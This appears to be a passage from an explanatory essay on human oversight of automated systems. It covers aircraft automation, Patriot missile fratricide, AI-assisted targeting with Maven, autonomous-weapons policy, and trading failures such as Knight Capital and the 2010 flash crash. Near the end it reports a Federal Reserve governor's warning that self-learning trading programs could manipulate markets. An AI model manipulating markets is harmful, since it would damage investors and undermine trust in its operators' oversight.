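The false announcement seems to have done no harm, and it erred on the side of caution, since controllers who believe a pilot is unconscious will clear the way and have an ambulance ready. But the software had detected a loss of pressure, not an unconscious pilot. Announcing "emergency landing in progress, pilot condition unknown" would have been true and just as urgent, and it would have warned controllers that a pilot might take over and change course. The mistake was harder to correct because the aircraft had lost contact with air traffic control, according to the FAA's statement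 in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

The FAA opened an investigation. The NTSB was gathering information to decide whether to do the same, AvBrief reported in *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*. Neither agency appears to have published findings on why the cabin lost pressure or how well the system performed.

In *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, Daleo (2026) still counted only one real emergency activation as of mid-October. A single success is very weak evidence of reliability, because on its own it rules out only success rates below 5% at the 95% confidence level. The case for Autoland therefore rests on certification tests, demonstrations, and how poor the alternative is. A passenger with no training would very probably do worse, but two conscious pilots with oxygen might well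 have landed the King Air just as safely.

### When the system itself is wrong

| | MCAS before the redesign | Auto GCAS | Autoland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information it uses | One angle-of-attack vane | Position, velocity and a terrain map | Position, terrain, weather, and signs that the pilot may be unable to fly |
| When it acts | As soon as the reading passes a threshold | When a crash is imminent | After a button press, a lack of pilot input or, in some aircraft, a loss of pressure |
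| How pilots can stop it | Trim switches interrupt it, and cut-out switches disable it | An override | They can disengage it |
| What pilots knew | Nothing before the first crash | What the system is for and how to override it | What the system is for, and that it is active |
| Effect of a false activation | Pushes the nose towards the ground | Pulls the aircraft up unexpectedly | Diverts and lands an aircraft that a pilot could have flown |

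Pilots could override all three systems, yet only MCAS caused crashes. The trim switches worked against MCAS, but using them also reset the software, which then pushed the nose down again. Pilots who did not know about MCAS had little reason to see these repeated pushes as one continuing fault. They oversaw the system in name only until they learned what was causing the pushes, and even this knowledge could come too late to help, as it did for the Ethiopian crew.

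The risk depends on the direction of an error as well as the number of sensors. An F-16 that pulls up by mistake moves away from the ground, although it could hit an aircraft above it. MCAS moved the aircraft towards the ground, often soon after takeoff, when there was little height to spare. Autoland has more ways to cause a crash because it controls the whole flight down to the runway. A wrong position or a badly judged landing could be fatal, especially if no one on board can fly.

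If Auto GCAS or Autoland fails to act, the people on board are usually no worse off than they would have been without it. But an unwanted MCAS activation endangered people on an aircraft that was otherwise flyable. The flight to Jakarta is close to a direct test of this, because the same aircraft with the same faulty vane flew safely once the crew had disabled MCAS. Boeing's records also list 27 stall warnings during or shortly after takeoff on 737s between 2001 and 2018. In 26 of those cases the crew chose to return, divert or continue to their destination, and the outcome of the remaining case is unknown.

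An easy override is also risky because an impaired pilot may use it when the system is right. A disoriented F-16 pilot may be certain that the aircraft is level and fight a correct pull-up, and a pilot short of oxygen may switch off Autoland. The Defence Blog notes that Auto GCAS needs no action from the pilot but that the pilot can override it. That is a reasonable compromise because the pull-up lasts only seconds and the pilot must act deliberately to stop it. Autoland runs for much longer, so a pilot who has recovered has time to check that taking over is wise, ideally by talking to a controller first.

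## Missile defence and targeting under time pressure

A missile battery under attack has no safe default. If it fires by mistake, it can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, and if it holds its fire, it can let a warhead through. By contrast, an F-16 that pulls up by mistake seldom hurts anyone. The battery's crew can override the software, as pilots can, but may have less than a minute to find out whether they should.

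Patriot, the US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, is conventional automation. Armed forces also use machine learning to help choose targets on the ground. There, the time pressure comes mostly from the number of targets commanders want to hit.

### How a Patriot battery decides

Suppose a missile approaches a battery at 1,200 metres a second and the radar first tracks it 100 kilometres away. The crew wants to destroy it at least 15 kilometres out, and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to get there. The missile covers the 85 kilometres in about 71 seconds, which leaves the crew about 56 seconds to notice it, work out what it is, decide whether to fire, and fire. If ten missiles arrive together, the crew has less than six seconds for each.

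These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real sequence, which Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley drew on more than 35 years of work on air defence systems as an Army psychologist.

1. The radar detects an object, and the software classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile.
2. The operators add what they know from headquarters and other units.
3. They apply the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when they may shoot.
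4. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.
5. The interceptor flies to the target. Operators can still abort it on the way.

The human is therefore in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that operators can halt an engagement but have few ways to influence how the software conducts it.

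Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. They used it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's ballistic missiles left no time for a person to take part in each step. According to Hawley, the Army was overconfident after the war, cut operators' training and gave the job to less experienced people. He had described the likely problems in an unpublished 1992 paper.

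### The British Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and shot it down, killing both airmen.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is an automatic exchange in which a ground unit sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft replies. The Tornado did not reply. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could also have checked a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the codes for it.

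The software classified the Tornado as a missile based on its flight path and the missing reply. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The crew then saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They were also short of information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry uses "autonomous" to describe this isolation, not automatic firing. FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks.

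The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but the training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the software to stop classifying it as an anti-radiation missile. Implanted defibrillators also did less harm when doctors set them to wait before treating. But a Patriot crew that waits when the missile is real risks being killed.

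US Central Command, which ran the war, disciplined nobody. It found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The American F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Two accounts differ on whether anyone decided to fire.

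According to Central Command's account in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook a U.S. Navy jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile. Each report made the operators elsewhere more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. The account does not explain how the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

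Hawley, who worked on the Army's later review of the human errors, gives a different explanation. After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker, found no missile, and homed in on White's jet.

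| | Tornado | F/A-18, Central Command's account | F/A-18, Hawley's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile | Not explained | Reported a ballistic missile that was not there |
| What people decided | To accept the classification and fire | To accept the reports and launch two interceptors | To make the launchers ready, without meaning to fire |
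| What released the missile | The crew | The crew, on the centre's order | The software, in automatic mode |

The accounts also differ on blame. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted, whereas Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls the board's judgement hindsight. His account explains more, but he wrote it 14 years after the event. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the shootings and warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

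If Hawley is right, the standby rule made things worse. It was supposed to give people a chance to stop a shot, but an officer who had forgotten, or never knew, that the batteries were in automatic mode could cause a launch by ordering them to prepare.

A person approved the shot in the Tornado case, but the approval was a weak check because the crew had almost no evidence except the software's own classification. Automation bias is usually an unwanted habit, but the Army had trained this crew to believe the software.

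### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot did its main job well in 2003. Its batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that Iraq fired at areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two mistaken shots amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties. The error rate per observation was even lower because the coalition had about 60 batteries and several could track the same aircraft. But Patriot crews fired at only 11 objects, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. The share was this high because genuine targets were rare. Tuberculosis cases are similarly rare in village screening, where most of the software's alerts are false.

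The Board thought largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but not a sky in which friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by 4,000 to 1. It recommended giving operators more control, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and repairing the encrypted IFF system, which had performed badly in many exercises.

Hawley is sceptical that more human control would help much. He quotes a general who described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Like Bainbridge, he doubts that people can supervise a system under these conditions, and he thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Army has since added false alarms to its training and encouraged operators to question the software's classifications. But when tests depart from the script, similar mistakes still occur.

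Requiring approval from higher up also has risks. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often no time to get permission to fire at a ballistic missile. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them.

Narrower classification criteria, working identification friend or foe (IFF) systems and safe corridors seem more promising than either remedy. They prevent misclassification without using up any of the minute the crew has to decide.

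Batteries now face much heavier attacks. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, US and allied forces fired at least 1,700 Patriot missiles in five weeks, according to FPRI's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026). That is about 49 a day, although crews may fire more than one at each target. The case for automatic mode is much stronger in such a war than it was in 2003, but friendly aircraft still have to fly in the same airspace, and a battery could shoot one down by mistake.

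### When people made the decision

On 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea from missiles and drones fired by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed group in Yemen. Shortly before midnight GMT, the cruiser fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier. The crew of the first jet ejected just before a missile hit it, and rescuers picked them up. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times reports that the ship's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

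The captain of USS Gettysburg believed the jets were cruise missiles, and the crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Navy investigators judged the decision to shoot wrong on the information available and "neither responsible nor prudent". People ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and an officer on watch let almost five minutes pass after the first report of a possible mistake without ordering a halt. The Navy also blamed a lack of joint training, as the cruiser had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shooting with the carrier's group.

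Equipment problems also misled the crew. The data link that shared aircraft positions had been down for three hours that evening, and the ship's IFF was faulty, though the sailors on duty did not know it. The ship also had to reduce its radar coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before the shots. The Navy later found the IFF software problem on other ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the system that controls the ships' weapons.

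In early March 2026, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait during Iranian attacks. All six crew members ejected safely. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reported that Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said it was still investigating. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Israel National News, reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the jets and hit all three aircraft.

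Such mistakes continue. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down in the Middle East after another US aircraft fired on it, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). The pilot survived. Two days later, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting".

### What these comparisons can prove

The Gettysburg case shows that having a person decide does not prevent this kind of error. A captain with a full crew in the ship's operations room made it twice in about a minute. The third shooting incident that the Defense Science Board examined in 2003 also involved human error, when the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they mistook for an enemy one.

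None of this shows that people make more mistakes than Patriot does in automatic mode. To compare them, we would need to know how many times each had to decide. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times in the 14 months before the Gettysburg's mistake. Two wrong shots are a smaller share of that total than Patriot's two in 11. But an attempted attack does not always lead to a shot, and a crew has much more time to respond to a slow drone than to a ballistic missile.

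Like the Patriot crew in Kuwait, the Gettysburg's captain relied on an IFF system that failed without his crew knowing. Software with the same inputs might have fired too. The Kuwaiti pilot may be a better example of unaided human error, but the evidence is one newspaper's report, which the military has not confirmed. If a ground battery fired the missiles instead, the case could count against automation.

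A working identification friend or foe (IFF) system would probably have protected the Tornado and both of the jets that the Gettysburg fired at, whether a person or a machine decided to fire. More careful crews might have protected them too, though the crew that fired on the Tornado had only a minute to decide.

### A thousand targets in a day

The enemy sets the pace in missile defence, but American commanders set much of it themselves in their strikes on the first day of the war with Iran. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of Maven, a system from the data company Palantir that uses machine learning to help officers find and choose targets, which works out to about one strike every 86 seconds.

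The people checking targets may have spent more than 86 seconds on each one, because officers can draw up lists before a war and many teams can work at once. If each target needed two hours of checking by one team, 1,000 targets would keep about 83 teams busy for 24 hours. Twenty teams working for the same 24 hours could give each target about 29 minutes. The public does not know how many people checked the Iranian targets or how early they began.

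Human approval can still become a formality when there are too many targets to check, as when a doctor approves forty prepared orders without reading them. An army that wants more targets each day without adding people to check them has to spend less time on each one, and it may be tempted to do so when software finds targets faster.

### The school in Minab

On that first day, a US strike hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Other reports put the number of children at about 120.

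Common Dreams, which strongly opposes the war, recounts in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* that preliminary findings in early March attributed the strike to a Tomahawk missile and outdated targeting information. A later Bloomberg investigation, carried by The Straits Times, reported that the Pentagon's investigators had identified flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. Newsweek adds that officials ignored warnings.

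Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

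Palantir's denial and the reported findings could both be true. If the records still listed the school as part of the base, software could process them correctly and still propose the school as a target. "Over-reliance" also describes a failure by the people who used the software. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether Maven proposed the building or whether anyone looked at a recent picture of it before approving the strike.

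The Pentagon opened its investigation in March. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related review of its intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By October, officials had told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months and that the Pentagon intended to withhold it until after the November elections. A Pentagon official said work was continuing. The report was still unpublished on 26 November. A draft defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to send the report to Congress within 30 days of completing it.

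A school does not move, so this decision did not have to be made within a minute. There may have been military reasons to hit many targets on the first day, but they justify skipping a check much less than an incoming missile does. A recent photograph of the building might have stopped the strike.

### The American rules

The main US rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. It treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (as quoted by Air University). Patriot in automatic mode fits this definition, but Maven does not if an officer approves each strike.

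The US Defense Department's revised directive on autonomous weapons took effect on 25 January 2023 (Scharre 2023, *NOTEWORTHY*). Some officials had treated the old version as a barrier to building such weapons at all, and according to Lawfare, the revision was mainly meant to clarify the policy. The directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

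The directive exempts many defensive systems from that senior review. A weapon qualifies if an operator supervises it, it targets equipment rather than people, and it defends an occupied base, ship or vehicle against very fast or very numerous attacks. Patriot's use against missiles fits these conditions well. However, the exemption depends on a weapon's intended targets, and in 2003 Patriot's software classified crewed aircraft as missiles.

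Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that officials can waive the senior review for "urgent military need". It also cites a 2019 congressional research report that found no weapon known to have gone through the review in its first seven years. That could mean the Pentagon built no weapon that required the review, or that the rule was too easy to avoid.

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the directive's definition should cover all the software used from finding a target to striking it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more limited update. A wider definition might bring systems such as Maven under the directive.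 That seems right after Minab, because software can shape a decision to kill without firing a weapon.

The Pentagon also changed its targeting guidance in April 2026 without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the guidance describes people as initiating actions today but foresees systems in which AI does so while people monitor it. This would move humans from in the loop to on the loop. The guidance adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. Asked about the guidance, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That statement describes present practice, so it does not contradict the guidance, but it offers little assurance about the future.

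The department is reorganising in the same direction. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal memo has since set deadlines for creating it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

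On missile defence, this position is closer to the American one than it sounds. A system that shoots only at missiles does not target people, so the treaty could allow it within limits, and the American exemption also excludes human targets. It is harder to judge whether Patriot is predictable enough. It had been in service for 19 years when, by Hawley's account, it surprised its commanders by firing at a missile that was not there. Limiting automatic fire to objects that fly like ballistic missiles would have protected the Tornado if the crew had also held its fire, but not the F/A-18, because the software had falsely detected such a missile.

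The United States and the Red Cross disagree much more about weapons that attack. The United States wants to decide under its own directive, which it can rewrite or waive, while the Red Cross wants law that binds every country that accepts it.

Countries discussed such a law in Geneva in November 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November they agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity and pointed to an October UN resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations.

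Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting those negotiations at once, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can also block a binding text in 2028. Countries that want a binding treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, but if the main producers of these weapons did not join, the treaty would not cover most of them.

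## Share trading faster than people can react

When something goes wrong in share trading, an exchange can stop all trading for a few minutes so that people can catch up. This is an alternative to letting automated systems act without a human, but it is not available to a missile crew, who cannot pause an incoming missile.

Investors often leave large orders to a program. Gensler (2010), then chair of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), described the process to a Senate committee. The investor picks settings from a menu, such as how long the trade may take and how much of the market's volume it may make up, and clicks "OK". The program then splits the order into many small ones and sends them without human intervention.

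Trading programs place orders too fast for a person to approve each one. In a crash on 6 May 2010, the last part of the fall took 5 milliseconds, according to a letter from CME Group, which runs the exchange where the crash began. People therefore supervise the programs by setting limits in advance and keeping the ability to switch a program off. This puts them on the loop for a sale that lasts an hour, even though they are out of the loop for each order within it.

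### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that carried out about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, a conventional program that split customers' orders and sent the pieces to exchanges, began to trade uncontrollably. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

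1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left its code on the router's servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled a customer's order. Nobody retested the function afterwards.
3. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work.
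4. On 1 August, orders arrived with that setting on. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete and kept trading.

The router made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owed $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, about $10 million for each minute of the failure. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

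Every step of an effective human response failed.

| Step | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Notice | From 8:01 a.m., staff received 97 automated emails about an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30 |
| Understand | Senior staff saw a large position building up at the open, but the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen lagged and did not show the account's limit |
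| Decide | Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading |
| Act | The engineers removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those as well |

The first email came 89 minutes before the market opened, leaving plenty of time to repair one server or keep the router off. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the failure by making these emails part of its monitoring. Knight would also have needed to make someone responsible for responding, since people who receive a group message can each assume that someone else is dealing with it.

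Even after the market opened, staff could have stopped the losses by disconnecting the router before looking for the fault. But this would have delayed customers' orders, and the router handled at least 1% of US share trading, so an engineer without clear authority might well have hesitated.

Software that enforced a limit would have stopped the router much faster. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about one second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, so it knew how to build them.

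Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the day of the 2010 crash, worries about European debt had already pushed US share prices down, and buyers were becoming scarce. A mutual fund company then decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, so selling it protects shareholders against a fall in prices.

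According to the CFTC and SEC's joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the company used a program with a target of selling 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. For example, if traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program's target for the next minute would be 900.

This rule is weak because volume can rise without any new long-term buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and hold only small positions, bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth. If this raised the volume to 50,000, the program's sales target would be 4,500. The program finished the sale in 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same number of contracts had taken the company more than five hours, using both manual orders and programs that took account of price and time.

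| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-Mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then starts to rise |
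| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling while the price is still rising |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |

The E-Mini was recovering by 2:46, but many individual shares were still falling. Trading firms had set their programs to pause after extreme price moves so that staff could check what was happening. They did not know whether the prices were real or a data error, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms withdrew, while some went back to trading by hand but could not keep up, like Waymo's overloaded remote workers in the December 2025 blackout.

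With so few buyers left, some orders to sell at any price were filled at a penny. Firms had posted these placeholder bids only because the rules required them to quote a price. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled these trades that evening.

Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the investigation, says in the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that the firms' pauses caused trouble because they did not happen together. Each firm had a good reason to stop and check, but shares kept trading while people took time to think. Procter & Gamble shares were down 23%, fell to 36% down within the next minute, and then rose by more than 25% in five minutes.

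### What caused the fall, and what ended it

The joint report traces the crash to the selling program, but others consider the program less important. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit" and pointed to nervous traders and the shortage of buyers. Berman notes that half of the program's sales came after 2:45, when the price was already recovering.

The report's figures partly support both views. Between 2:32 and 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of the net sales by long-term investors. But those investors sold only about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought, so without the program, the two groups would have been roughly in balance. This assumes everyone else would have traded the same way, which is doubtful because the program's selling also changed what other traders did.

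The role of high-frequency traders in the crash is also disputed. Berman rejects both the claim that they caused it and the claim that they steady prices. Seventeen such firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the value of share trading that day, about as much as usual, and became net sellers as prices fell.

CME Group (2010) credits its five-second pause with starting the rally. The company has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports it, since the E-Mini rose by nearly 4% within three minutes of reopening. Five seconds is hardly enough for a person to notice and understand a problem, so the pause probably worked mainly by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another and letting new buy orders arrive. People did their checking over the following quarter of an hour.

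### Limits on firms, shares and the whole market

New rules after the 2010 crash set limits at three levels. At the first level, an SEC rule adopted in November 2010 requires brokers to have controls that stop certain orders from reaching the market. These are mistaken orders and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset financial limit. The rule already applied to Knight in 2012. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and decided that they complied, but the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

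The next level is the individual share. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any stock whose price moved by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). At first the rule covered only S&P 500 stocks. By October, according to Berman, it also covered stocks in the broader Russell 1000 index and some funds that track them. Price bands later replaced this rule, preventing trades outside set limits and pausing trading if the price does not move back from the limit by itself. Regulators also banned the placeholder quotes that had allowed shares to trade for a penny.

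The third level is the whole market. US exchanges introduced market-wide halts, or circuit breakers, in 1988, after share prices fell by 22.6% in a day. In 2010 the first halt required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the index fell by only about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because a halt at that threshold could not begin after 2:30 p.m.

Since 2012, the thresholds have been falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recommended keeping these thresholds. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator formed the group, with advisers from large trading firms, to study four halts during the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic.

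| Date in March 2020 | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34 a.m. | 8.0% down | 7.6% down |
| 12 | 9:35 a.m. | 9.6% down | 9.5% down |
| 16 | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | 12.2% down | 12% down |
| 18 | 12:56 p.m. | 9.8% down | 5.2% down |

Prices fell further after every halt because of bad news about the pandemic, which a pause could not change. The further falls therefore do not show that the halts failed. In 2010, by contrast, a large part of the fall came from programs reacting to one another, and a pause can interrupt that.

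### Whether halts calm the market

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins and so trigger it, which economists call the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model in which price swings and trading increase sharply as the market nears the threshold for a halt. Their analysis of market data supported the model's predictions. They found that halts can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether people trade mainly to share risks or to speculate irrationally.

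The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect in March 2020. It argued that the 7% threshold had not attracted prices, because they kept falling after the halts. This argument is weak, since traders could have rushed to sell before the threshold and still found reasons to sell after it. Research from the exchanges' trade body, WFE, provides more relevant evidence. It found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. But exchanges run the halts, so both groups were judging their own side's work.

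Other evidence from those four days is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold, although on three of the days they then stayed near it for most of the session. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found larger price swings immediately after trading reopened, but also more buying of the worst-hit shares. It concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

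The strongest signs of harm come from halts with thresholds close together. In October 1997 a 4.5% fall stopped US trading for 30 minutes. Prices fell again when trading resumed, and within half an hour a second halt closed the market for the day, with prices down 7.2%. According to the working group, traders may have sold faster because the second threshold was close and reaching it would end the session. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause followed by a full closure at 7%. The market reached both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the system.

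Even the Chinese evidence is mixed. Jian, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, found that sudden price jumps in Chinese index futures became more likely as a halt approached, but overall volatility stayed stable. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, report that nearly three decades of research have not settled the argument over halts. A reasonable reading is that some traders do rush to trade before a halt, and that short halts with widely spaced thresholds give them less reason to.

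### AI models that sell together

Central banks now worry that trading systems based on machine learning will act alike. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, from April 2025, warns that firms with more advanced AI could take similar positions and react in the same way under stress, which would deepen a fall in prices. According to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*, the Bank also thinks AI could help firms manage risk, so that fewer of them have to sell in a hurry.

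The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system for the G20 countries, warned in October 2025 that many institutions depend on the same models and on hardware from a few suppliers, and that the authorities' monitoring was still at a very early stage, according to InfoCom's *Οι ρυθμιστές κρούουν τον κώδωνα του κινδύνου για την ΤΝ στις τράπεζες* (2025). Members of an expert group noted in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) that speed and shared dependencies can make firms fail together even when their models differ.

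In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, also warned of herd-like trading and said that self-learning programs could manipulate markets. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87% of the contacts the Fed surveyed named AI as a risk to the financial system. That figure is weak evidence about trading, because the contacts' worries included cyberattacks and the financing of AI companies.

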